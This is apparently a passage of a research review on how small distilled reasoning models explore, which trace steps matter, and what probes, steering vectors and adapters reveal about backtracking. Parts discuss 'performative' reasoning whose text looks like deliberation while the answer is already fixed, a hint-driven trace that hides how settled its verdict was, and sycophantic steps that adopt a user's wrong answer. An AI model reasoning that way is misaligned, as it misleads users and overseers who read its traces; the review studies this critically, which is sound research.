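Sharma links distillation to the DeepSeek model's reliability and reduced exploration. Studies of pass@k don't support that link as a general rule. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), a distilled model had a clearly higher pass@k than its base model at every $k$, so distillation had widened the range of problems it could solve. Training on a teacher's traces can also narrow a model, depending on how the training data are arranged. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Olmo-7B, an open base model, increasingly concentrated its probability on a few ways of reasoning, even though the training set as a whole contained diverse ones. The model lost much less coverage, the range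 of problems it solves in at least one of many attempts, when the training data included diverse ways of reasoning for individual problems. If the two small models turned out to differ in pass@k, their training data would be an obvious possible explanation.

### Changes of course within a trace

Counting words such as "Wait" is a simple way to look for exploration within a trace. *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) tests how well this works for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and a larger Llama model on competition problems. Two other language models labelled each step, and more than 90 percent of the steps beginning with "Wait" counted as reflection. The labelling models could read the word "Wait", so some of this agreement comes from the word itself. More importantly, reflection does not have to involve a new approach. Step 4 of the baker's trace begins with "Wait" and corrects a number,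 but the plan stays the same.

*ReJump* (2025) represents a reasoning trace as a tree of partial solutions and the jumps a model makes between them. This representation yields six measures, including the number of solutions tried, the average distance of a jump, and the rates at which the model verifies or forgets earlier results. The baker's trace would contain two attempted solutions, 12 and 16, that lie close together. Distilled models with 14 billion parameters explored and verified more than their base models, and also forgot more. In the same analysis, models with similar accuracy sometimes differed considerably on these measures.

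*Topology of Reasoning* (2025) builds its maps from the activations in a network's hidden layers and follows the path that a trace takes through them. *The Shape of Reasoning* (2025) lists the usual measures for such maps. A loop is a return to a point already visited, and the diameter is the length of the shortest route between the two points farthest apart. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had a larger diameter than its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, in every layer the researchers examined. They interpret this as broader exploration. However, reasoning models write much longer traces, and a longer path can reach more distant points even if it is aimless.

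Both results conflict with Sharma's suggestion that distillation makes a model more reliable but less exploratory. They do not refute it for the 1.5B model, because they come from much larger models that were compared with base models, not with Qwen3-0.6B.

*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) offers the measure closest to Sharma's contrast. The method extracts the claims in a trace, links each claim to those that follow from it, and treats the reasoning as a random walk along the links. An entropy score shows whether the walk spreads over many claims or stays on a few. A second score, reasoning flow efficiency, measures how much of the walk stays within the smallest set of claims that specifies the solution. Both scores need a reliable way to extract claims, and the second also needs a known solution. The method was developed for puzzles, but it might also suit grade-school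 problems with short worked solutions.

Several of these measures could support parts of Sharma's reading. The DeepSeek model would be the more consistent one if its answers had lower entropy on equally difficult problems. Qwen3-0.6B would be the more exploratory one if it produced more distinct solutions per trace, or if its score rose more steeply from pass@1 to pass@k. We would need the share of sudden and gradual climbs in traces of similar length to call one model concentrated and the other distributed.

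Whether such a test is fair would depend on the problems chosen. Under the design of Bogdan and colleagues, both models would have to solve each problem between a quarter and three quarters of the time. GSM8K may have few such problems, since the DeepSeek model solves most of the dataset. A harder set such as MATH might have more, although Qwen3-0.6B would fail many of the problems that are moderately difficult for the DeepSeek model. If a difference persisted on the shared problems across several independent runs, with 50 or more rollouts per step, it would be hard to attribute to accuracy or noise.

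## Whether the text or the activations show which steps matter

Estimating the effect of every step in a trace takes thousands of rollouts, so researchers often have a language model read the trace and pick out the steps that look important, which takes far less computation. Du and colleagues tested whether this works. They open with two steps from one trace on a competition geometry problem. Step 220 reads "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again." Step 305 reads "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." Step 220 did not change the probability that the model would reach its final answer, but step 305 raised it from about 52 to 94 percent because it led the model to a sign error in point A's position.

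The two steps are similar, but only step 305 specifies a place to look. But many specific suspicions in a long trace lead nowhere. To recognise this one as important, a reader would have to know that point A was in the wrong place and that, without this step, the model would have reached a different answer in about half of its rollouts.

### What a reader can find in the text

Du and colleagues turned off thinking mode in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and collected ten responses to each of 180 problems. The problems came in equal numbers from GSM8K, MATH500 and four sets of American competition problems (AMC 2023 and AIME 2024 to 2026). They treated each paragraph of a response as a step. A consequential step was again one that very probably changed the chance of reaching the response's own final answer by more than 0.1. Only 1.8 percent of the 1.7B model's steps were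 consequential in the main test set, and 2.3 percent in AMC 2023.

Four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters acted as judges. Each judge received the problem, the reference answer, the complete response and one step from it, and rated the step's effect from −1 to 1. The judges therefore had hindsight that someone watching a model reason would not have.

The researchers ranked all steps by their ratings and checked how many consequential steps came near the top. At any cut-off, precision is the share of steps above it that are consequential, and recall is the share of all consequential steps that are above it. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.02 for a random one, because about 2 percent of steps are consequential. Even a ranking based on the true effects would score below 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts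 and contain errors. To estimate a realistic maximum, or noise ceiling, the researchers used half of the rollouts to predict the labels from the other half, which gave a PR-AUC of about 0.6.

The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065, about a ninth of the ceiling. On AMC 2023 it scored 0.080, about a sixth of the ceiling there. Smaller judges did worse. The researchers also had judges estimate the probability of the final answer after each step, then calculated the change from each step to the next, but this method did no better than chance with judges of any size.

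Training helped considerably. The researchers fine-tuned the same four models as "critics" on measured values from five of the six problem sets, then tested them on held-out responses.

| | Correct responses | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| PR-AUC of the critics | 0.065–0.10 | 0.28–0.30 |
| Noise ceiling for PR-AUC | 0.51–0.64 | about 0.6 |
| Share of consequential steps in the critics' top 0.5% | 8–16% | 55–60% |
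| Noise ceiling for that share | 72% | about 62% |

A critic that flags only a few steps is therefore good at finding where an incorrect response settled on its wrong answer, but poor at finding what made a correct response succeed. It may do well on incorrect responses partly because the step that states the final answer is often consequential in them and is easy to spot.

The contrast also depends on which answer the researchers track. When they tracked the correct answer instead of the one the response gave, the critics did worse overall, and relative to chance they did at least as well on correct responses as on incorrect ones. The two answers are the same in a correct response, so only the labels in incorrect responses change. In those, a critic can apparently recognise a step that commits the model to a particular wrong answer more easily than a step that leads it away from the right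 one.

A critic's failure does not prove that the information is missing from the text. The critics were trained on responses to at most 150 problems, and more data might improve them, although increasing model size did not help much, since the 1.7B critic did about as well as the 27B one. There is still reason to expect a limit, because a step effect compares a step with whatever else the model might have written, and those alternatives do not appear in the trace. For example, a reader can check that 3 × 12 is 36 in the baker's trace, but the trace contains no information about how often the model would have got it wrong.

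### Successful traces without a decisive step

Du and colleagues found that the correct answer was likely throughout 61 percent of Qwen3-1.7B's thinking traces, meaning that at least 32 of 50 rollouts from every step reached it. Without thinking mode, this was true of 24 percent of responses, and almost all of the increase came from responses in which the correct answer would otherwise never have become likely. Thinking traces are full of doubts, restarts and alternative approaches, but when a trace ends correctly, this exploration is not necessarily the reason.

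In those 61 percent, the model would have succeeded at least as often as it failed from every point in the trace. A "Wait" in such a trace may correct something, but it doesn't rescue a solution that would probably have failed. Visible exploration is therefore a poor guide to why a particular trace succeeded.

Du and colleagues also conclude that thinking mode helps because more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. The data don't quite support this. The value at the start is based on complete rollouts, including their reasoning, so it can be high even if the model needs that reasoning every time. The comparison between the two modes suggests that the reasoning matters, because the same network succeeds less often without it. Some of the increase may also come from omitting the longest thinking traces, many of which were probably failures.

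### A hint that settles the answer

Researchers often test whether a trace is honest by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether the trace mentions it. Du and colleagues used such a hint to see how it changes the effects of the steps. They chose 100 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had clearly judged each poster to be at fault. Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking mode on, gave a verdict on each post. A second version of the prompt included a sentence claiming that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong.

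The hint raised agreement with the supposed expert from 37 to 95 percent. Responses contained at least one consequential step 58 percent of the time without the hint and 15 percent with it. The same pattern held for posts on which the model agreed with the expert without the hint, so it does not arise only when the model changes its verdict.

The drop in consequential steps is partly arithmetic, because if the hint makes one verdict nearly certain from the start, there is little left for any step to change. It is more surprising that the traces still read like deliberation. In one case, a man has insulted a colleague to stop her advances. With the hint, the model writes several paragraphs about his intentions, his friend's advice and her distress, and repeatedly returns to whether he went too far, but the probability of its verdict stays close to 1 throughout. Near the end, the trace cites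 the expert's opinion as the basis for its conclusion. A test that only checks whether a trace mentions the hint would count this one as honest, although the verdict was predictable long before the mention.

### Answers that are available early

Rollouts show that an outcome is predictable, but not whether the model could already give the answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested this by comparing three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished trace:

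- A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. Here it predicts which of four options the model will choose.
- Forced answering has the model choose an option immediately.
- A monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the text so far and names the option it points to, or replies "N/A" if the text doesn't yet favour one.

If the probe and the forced answer are right long before the monitor is, the model can already produce the answer while its text still reads as if the question were open. The researchers call such reasoning "performative".

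They tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning of the trace, and the monitor matched their accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved as the reasoning went on.

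The researchers compared how fast the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose over a trace. A value near 0 means they improved at about the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so by this measure its reasoning remained partly performative even on the hard questions.

How accurately a probe predicts the final answer depends heavily on the type of probe. A linear probe, which reads the activations at a single token, averaged 31.9 percent accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, where random guessing gives 25 percent. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and combines them, reached 88.0 percent. The same attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.2 percent, which suggests that it does not simply memorise answers. The activations evidently contain information about the final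 answer, but not in a fixed form at every token.

In a practical test that supports the finding, the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning once the probe was 95 percent confident and used the probe's answer. On MMLU-Redux, this preserved 97 percent of the original accuracy and saved 68 percent of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80 percent threshold also preserved 97 percent of the accuracy but saved only half of the tokens.

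"Performative" may still be too strong a word. The monitor was instructed to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, so it would lag behind the probe even if the text contained hints. The model may also have a good first guess without being committed to it, just as a student who sees at a glance that option B is probably right may still genuinely check the other three. The clearest cases of performative reasoning are traces in which the model's confidence never changes. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option over 90 percent confidence before the reasoning began, yet DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

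Probe accuracy varies with model size as well as question difficulty. On MMLU-Redux, the best probes for the distilled DeepSeek models averaged 55.4 percent accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters, 64.5 at 7 billion, 71.8 at 14 billion and 73.4 at 32 billion. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace, so the model's activations do not seem to encode its answer early on these questions. They might on GSM8K, since the model solves most of those problems. Its forced answers were also much less accurate than the probe, perhaps because a small model answers poorly when its reasoning is cut off.

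### Whether "Wait" marks a change of mind

If a model writes "Wait" while its confidence in an answer stays high, the word presumably doesn't reflect real doubt. Boppana and colleagues used Gemini to find three kinds of turning point in the traces: backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 percent throughout. These made up 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 traces on MMLU-Redux.

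These confident traces contained 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096. A ratio of about two to one does not justify the claim in the abstract of *Reasoning Theater* that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in confidence. Expressions of doubt are more common when the model is less certain, but a fair number appear when the probe detects no doubt.

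The timing of reconsiderations relative to shifts in the probe's confidence is even less clear. In DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU-Redux, a reconsideration was about twice as likely in the ten steps after a shift as it was elsewhere, but this relationship disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, reconsiderations seemed to come before the shifts instead, and the results changed substantially when the researchers varied the window or the size of shift they counted. They conclude that no simple local pattern links the two. The word "Wait" is not enough on its own to show a real change, though it may reflect one. On a question about Python, for example, DeepSeek-R1 noticed a difference between two versions of the language, and the probe's prediction changed at around the same step.

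### Decorative steps

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* turns its number-changing test into a score for each step. The model has to answer immediately, both with the earlier steps intact and with their numbers altered too, and the researchers record how much the change to the step shifts the probability of the original answer in each case. The "true-thinking score" is the average size of the two shifts:

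$$\text{TTS}=\tfrac12\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}|+|\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\big)$$

The second test matters most for checks. Suppose the baker's trace ends with "Check: 16 + 20 = 36". If the earlier steps are intact, the model can answer 16 without the check, so changing it has no effect. If the earlier numbers are wrong, a correct check might still lead the model back to 16. If a check makes no difference in either case, these tests detect no contribution from it.

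The researchers call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, so neither shift can exceed one percentage point. On MATH problems, nearly 60 percent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Decorative and influential steps alternated within the same trace. In one example, Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression and then recalculated it in full to check the result. Spoiling the recalculation changed the probability of the answer by less than one part in a billion.

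Models also write such steps on hard problems. On the AIME competition problems, the steps of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had an average score of about 0.03, and only 6.4 percent scored above 0.3. *Reasoning Theater* found that the text and the internal answer matched more closely on harder questions. The two findings differ but are compatible, because a model may need its reasoning as a whole and still write many steps that it could do without.

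*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* finds fewer decorative steps in larger models, whereas Boppana and colleagues find more performative reasoning in them. These results may not conflict, because the two studies use different tasks and compare different sets of models. The decorative-step results come from models by several developers, which may write traces of very different lengths, and a model that repeats itself more will have a higher share of redundant steps whatever its size. Boppana and colleagues compare distilled DeepSeek models, which share a teacher and a training procedure, so their results are better evidence about the effect of size, at least for questions that mostly test knowledge.

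The scores carry useful information. When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and had the model answer from the rest, accuracy on MATH stayed nearly the same. Removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. But this shows only that the model can answer without the low-scoring steps once the others exist, and it may have needed some of them to write the others. A plan such as step 2 of the baker's trace is no longer needed once the calculation is complete, and a method that forces an immediate answer will score it low even before then, for the same reason that forced answers undervalue plans in *Thought Anchors*.

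### Probes for the steps that matter

The text may show only part of what makes a step important, and the activations might show more. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that small probes on a model's activations can identify the sentences that score high under resampling, using a tiny fraction of the compute that resampling requires. It also argues that this result suggests resampling scores reflect real properties of the model's computation rather than artifacts of the measurement.

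This last argument is weak, because a probe can learn to predict an artifact too. False anchors are most common when the model's chance of success is near one half, so a probe that detects the model's certainty could predict where they will occur. It could also do well by detecting plans and expressions of doubt, which tend to score higher than calculations and are easy to recognise in the text. To show that the activations contain information the text doesn't, a probe has to beat a classifier that uses only the text.

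*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń, 2026) made such a comparison for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Each test conversation built up some personal pressure and ended with a school science question and a wrong suggestion. In one, the user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggests that tidal waves are typical of tectonic plate boundaries. The model at first favours the correct answer, but in its fifth sentence it refers to the village and leans towards the user's suggestion. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly more than half the time without such pressure.

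They sampled 20 rollouts at every sentence. They called a sentence a sycophantic anchor if it lowered the share of correct answers by at least 50 percentage points, and a correct anchor if it raised the share by at least that much. They then applied a linear probe to the activations at the end of each sentence and measured its balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, so guessing gives 50 percent.

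| Model | Sycophantic or correct anchor | Sycophancy at the end of the prompt | Sycophancy at the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 84.6% | 55.1% | 72.9% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 79.3% | 66.7% | 78.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.1% | 63.2% | 74.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 73.8% | 68.3% | 76.8% |

Duszenko and colleagues conclude that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning rather than being settled by the prompt. That is plausible for the Llama model, where the probe is close to chance before the reasoning starts. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the probe has already reached about two thirds of its eventual improvement over chance by the end of the prompt, so much of what it detects is present before the model starts writing.

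On the Llama model, the probe did 15.2 percentage points better than a classifier based on word frequencies in the text. On Falcon-H1R, a model with a partly different architecture, it did 8.7 points worse. Duszenko and colleagues suggest that Falcon stores the relevant information in components that their probe did not read. But the Falcon figures are hard to interpret, because the paper reports 79.3 percent accuracy for a probe at layer 34 and elsewhere says that probes at the same layer performed at chance.

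Another problem is that the labels probably cover long stretches of text and not just turning points. The Llama model's 101 sycophantic traces contained 1,462 sycophantic anchors, or more than 14 per trace. The share of correct answers cannot keep falling by 50 points unless it recovers in between. Traces averaged only about 20 sentences, which leaves hardly any room for that many falls and recoveries unless the sycophantic traces were much longer than average. If the labels are this broad, a probe could score well by detecting that a trace is sycophantic, without identifying the sentence that made it so.

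### Reading a verdict before it is given

An informal project by JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz, participants in the ARENA AI safety training programme, applied similar methods to legal reasoning. They used 92 invented criminal cases, each with evidence on both sides. After every sentence of a trace by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they inserted the word "VERDICT:" and compared the model's scores for "innocent" and "guilty". They trained probes on 16 cases to predict this leaning from the activations, and tested the probes on other cases.

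An attention probe predicted the right side for 95 percent of sentences, and a linear probe did so for 72 percent. Another type of probe was right only 24 percent of the time, apparently because it always gave the same verdict. If so, always giving the opposite verdict would have been right about 76 percent of the time, which is slightly better than the linear probe but well below the attention probe.

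The probe predicts which way the model leans but doesn't identify which sentences matter. The leaning moved back and forth as the trace went through the evidence, and sometimes changed sides near the end. In one drug case, it swung towards "guilty" after a sentence about the quantity and back towards neutral after one about an innocent use for the scales. These shifts contrast with the fixed confidence that *Reasoning Theater* found on easy questions, and they fit the view that whether a model commits early depends on the task.

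JeaniceK and colleagues also resampled sentences with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the 18 most ambiguous cases. The influential sentences mostly recalled facts of the case, whereas plans and expressions of doubt had ranked highest in mathematics. The project took only five days, but if the result holds, someone who learned to spot important sentences from mathematical traces would pick the wrong ones in a legal argument.

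### What a probe result does not prove

A successful probe shows that researchers can extract a piece of information from the activations, but not that the network uses it. For example, a network processing the baker's problem will probably carry some trace of the text's mention of bread, and a probe could find it even though the answer does not depend on it. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and observe whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

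An unsuccessful probe does not show that the information is absent, either. The attention probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer 88 percent of the time from the same activations in which a linear probe found almost nothing about it. Duszenko and colleagues also explained more of the variation in a model's leaning with a nonlinear predictor than with a linear one. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the share rose from 28 to 48 percent.

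This makes it risky to compare models by how well probes work on them. Each model needs its own probes, and training may succeed for one model and fail for another. When Boppana and colleagues trained a probe on every layer of the 14B distilled model, most failed while a few did well, and they suspect the cause was unstable training rather than a real difference between layers. If a probe for important steps worked better on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B than on Qwen3-0.6B, the gap could come from the probes or from differences in the models' accuracy or trace length. Researchers would have to rule these out before treating the gap as evidence about how the two models reason.

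## What in the network produces backtracking and planning, and what distillation copies

Researchers have changed models' activations to find out what produces backtracking and expressions of doubt, the behaviours that make a trace look exploratory. In several small distilled models, they found activation directions and components that control how often these behaviours appear. Where these components came from also matters, because a distilled model may have copied only its teacher's phrasing or also some of its teacher's internal workings.

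### How to build a steering vector

As a language model processes a token, each layer adds its output to a running total, a list of numbers called the residual stream. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, this list has 1,536 entries. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the residual stream while the model writes. If the vector works, adding it makes a behaviour more frequent and subtracting it makes the behaviour rarer.

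Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, built such vectors for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and two larger distilled models:

1. The model writes traces for 500 tasks, which range from probability questions to lateral-thinking puzzles.
2. GPT-4o divides the traces into passages and labels each with one of six behaviours, including deduction, backtracking and stating uncertainty.
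3. For each layer, the researchers average the activations over the passages with a given label. They include the token just before each passage, since the change of behaviour may begin there.
4. They subtract the average over the whole dataset, then rescale the difference to the size of an average activation.

Before the rescaling, the vector is simply

$$u=\bar a_{\text{behaviour}}-\bar a_{\text{all}}.$$

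Suppose the residual stream had only two entries, and their averages were (1, 2) over all text and (1, 5) around backtracking. The vector would be the difference, (0, 3), so adding it would raise the second entry and leave the first unchanged.

Every layer yields its own candidate vector. To choose between them, the researchers estimated how much each one would change the model's next-token prediction just before the behaviour begins. Running the model again for every candidate would be expensive, so they used a linear approximation called attribution patching:

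$$\Delta L\approx u\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the activation and $L$ measures the change in the prediction. In the 1.5B model, they chose layer 17 for backtracking and layer 18 for uncertainty. The score measures only how much a vector changes the prediction, not whether it makes backtracking more likely, so the main evidence comes from steering.

On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors for backtracking and uncertainty increased the share of tokens that showed these behaviours, and subtracting them reduced it. The effects were consistent across the distilled models. The paper shows their sizes in a chart but gives no table of figures.

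This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, but it depends on GPT-4o's labels, which the researchers found were sometimes wrong. They define backtracking as abandoning one approach for another, but GPT-4o might also apply the label to a "Wait" that only corrects a sum, as in the baker's trace. The vectors for backtracking and uncertainty point in partly similar directions, although the researchers conclude from their steering experiments that the two behaviours have different mechanisms.

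There is less evidence about planning, which is not one of the six labels. A plan like step 2 of the baker's trace would probably count as initialization or deduction. The researchers didn't steer either, because ordinary models devote about as much of their text to them as distilled models do.

### A signal that the base model already has

A distilled model might acquire its backtracking direction during distillation or inherit it from its base model. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran both models on the same traces, written by the distilled model, and computed a backtracking vector from each model's activations. The vectors worked best when computed from activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually near the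 start of the previous sentence.

The two vectors were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Either one made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" more often, and the base model's vector worked about as well as the distilled model's own. The base model therefore already has a signal that can trigger backtracking in the distilled model, but neither vector made the base model write these words more often. Ward and colleagues conclude that training repurposed an existing representation.

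The vector must act through later layers rather than simply raising the probability of the word "wait". When the researchers converted the base model's vector directly into scores for the next token, "wait" and "but" received no significant boost. It isn't clear what the vector represents. The direction was active through much of the text, and backtracking sometimes occurred without it, so it would make a poor probe even though it works for steering. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that together produce backtracking.

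They also tried several other changes to the activations, including vectors for deduction and problem setup, and none increased hesitation as much. But random noise also increased it somewhat, and the model's text seemed to stay coherent. Some of the hesitation may therefore be a response to any disturbance in the activations, so a steering experiment without such controls would overstate how specific its vector is.

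### Whether steering can replace reasoning training

If a base model already has the signals it needs, steering it at the right moments might make it reason like a trained model. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, built a hybrid of two models to test this. They first used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that finds recurring patterns in activations, to sort each reasoning model's sentences into between 5 and 15 categories. They then trained one steering vector per category for the base model. The hybrid works as follows:

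1. The base model and the reasoning model each predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the autoencoder picks a category from the reasoning model's activations.
4. The hybrid adds the vector for that category to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token.

The reasoning model thus determines when to steer and towards which behaviour, but the base model has to do the work. The researchers measured how much of the difference in accuracy this recovers:

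$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{hybrid}-\text{base}}{\text{reasoning model}-\text{base}}$$

They compared distilled DeepSeek models with Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. These are some of the results on GSM8K:

| Reasoning model | Base accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Reasoning model's accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 74.0% | 73.5% | 90.8% | −3.0% |
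| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | 51.9% | 68.1% | 74.7% | 71.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 31.8% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 93.6% |

Across three sets of math problems, the hybrids recovered an average of 76 percent for the four reinforcement-learning models. The paper reports 11 percent for distillation, but this appears to include QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. For the four purely distilled models, the hybrids recovered an average of about 8.5 percent, and essentially nothing for the two smallest.

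The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, whereas distillation teaches new ones. The comparison between the two 1.5B models is confounded because the distilled one started from a base model specialised in mathematics. The 32B models share a base, though, and average recovery was still about 68 percent after reinforcement learning and 20 percent after distillation.

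The low figure for distillation is harder to interpret than the high one for reinforcement learning. If steering recovers most of a gap, the base model must already have had most of the ability needed. But when steering fails, as the researchers acknowledge, either the base model may lack the ability or the method may not have found the right vectors.

The distilled Llama model appears in both studies, with consistent results. Its base model has a signal for backtracking, but steering it did not cause backtracking in Ward and colleagues' experiment or improve answers in the hybrid. Distillation probably built new connections from existing signals to behaviour. None of these experiments tested Qwen3-0.6B. Its training combined a teacher's traces with token-by-token correction of its own text, so it could resemble either group.

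The hybrid's results also don't show how much planning contributes. The researchers give setting a subgoal as one example of a reasoning mechanism, but they measured the benefit of all the category vectors together.

### What distillation changed in one small model

Another approach is to isolate everything that training changed and examine it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, did this for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They focused on the MLPs, the parts of each layer that, unlike attention heads, process every token position separately. In each layer they trained an adapter, $T$, to supply the difference between the two models:

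$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x)+T(x)\approx\text{MLP}_{\text{distilled}}(x)$$

Each adapter has 8,192 features, but only a few are active at any token, so the researchers could examine them individually. When they put the base model's MLPs into the distilled model without adapters, the resulting model showed little sign of reasoning. Adding the adapters made its responses as long as the original distilled model's and typically recovered 50 to 90 percent of the accuracy that distillation had added.

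A language model classified a sample of 7,000 features by the text that activated them. Only 8.6 percent were related to reasoning behaviours, while about 37 percent were related to technical content and 48 percent to general language. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may work more by adding knowledge of mathematics and science than by adding ways to reason. They call the count a rough proxy, and it probably is, because a few features can greatly affect what the model does.

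In one example of hesitation, the model correctly found that the answer to a competition problem was 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". When the researchers traced this prediction, the largest contributions came from features that directly promote words of hesitation. These depended partly on "template" features, which respond to the formatting tokens around the prompt. The proposed answer made no meaningful contribution, and the researchers found no features that checked it or represented doubt.

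This looks more like a habit of writing "Wait" than a response to a detected error, though the answer was correct, so there was no error to detect. The analysis also takes the base model's computation as given, and a check inside it might not appear as a separate feature. Hu and colleagues did find similar patterns elsewhere, including one place where a typo in the prompt seemed to have confused the model.

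To test whether the features cause hesitation, they removed them from the adapters or added them to the model without adapters.

| Change | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| All adapter features | 5.5 |
| Hesitation features removed | 1.5 |
| Hesitation and template features removed | 0.5 |
| No adapter features | Near 0 |
| Only template features added | 0.2 |
| Only hesitation features added | 1.5 |
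| Both types added | 8.2 |

The two groups contain 5,623 features, about 2.4 percent of the total. Removing or adding as many as 50,000 random features had a smaller effect. The researchers selected the hesitation features because they promote words such as "wait", so removing them predictably makes those words rarer. The drop in average response length, from about 7,800 tokens to 3,500 without the two groups, is more informative.

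Accuracy did not change on three of the four benchmarks. On the fourth, the AIME 2025 competition problems, it fell from 26 to 20 percent, or about two of the 30 problems. Suppressing the same features in the original distilled model also shortened its responses but slightly lowered its accuracy. The researchers suppressed them at only half strength there because full strength made the text incoherent.

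### From a hesitation switch to a strategy

These experiments are good evidence that small distilled models contain something like a control for hesitation. Researchers can turn it up or down, and random changes of a similar kind have much less effect. These results challenge the claim that "Wait" is only a word in the text, with no distinct process behind it.

An exploratory strategy would have to respond to the problem and change which approaches the model tries. The features that Hu and colleagues found respond partly to the prompt's formatting, and the model solves most problems about as well without them. These results fit Du and colleagues' finding that the correct answer was already likely throughout most of one model's thinking traces, however much doubt the text expressed.

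The switch also doesn't distinguish one model from another. Venhoff and colleagues' vectors worked in every distilled model they steered, including the one that Sharma calls "consistent", so finding a similar vector in Qwen3-0.6B would not show that the model is exploratory. To distinguish the two models, researchers would need to find a component that affects how many different approaches a model tries on the same problem, or how widely its answers vary, and show that it works differently in each.

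### Which parts of a teacher's traces matter

Distilled models pick up their teacher's vocabulary. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) finds that, on the AIME 2024 problems, a distilled model uses logical connectives and human-sounding expressions at rates close to DeepSeek-R1's. But a model could copy these words without copying the reasoning they usually accompany.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) damaged the training data in different ways to find out what student models need from a trace. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from an early version of QwQ-32B, then repeated the training with altered traces. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

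| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training on traces | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning keywords, such as "wait", removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

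The structure of a trace matters more than the content of its individual steps, but Li and colleagues overstate the contrast when they conclude that content has little effect. Correct traces raised accuracy by 9.6 points, while traces with wrong answers raised it by 6.4, a third less. Replacing 70 percent of the digits with random ones removed nearly half the benefit, and replacing all of them ruined the model's performance. Differences of two or three points may be noise, since removing a fifth of the keywords appeared to do slightly more harm than removing all of them.

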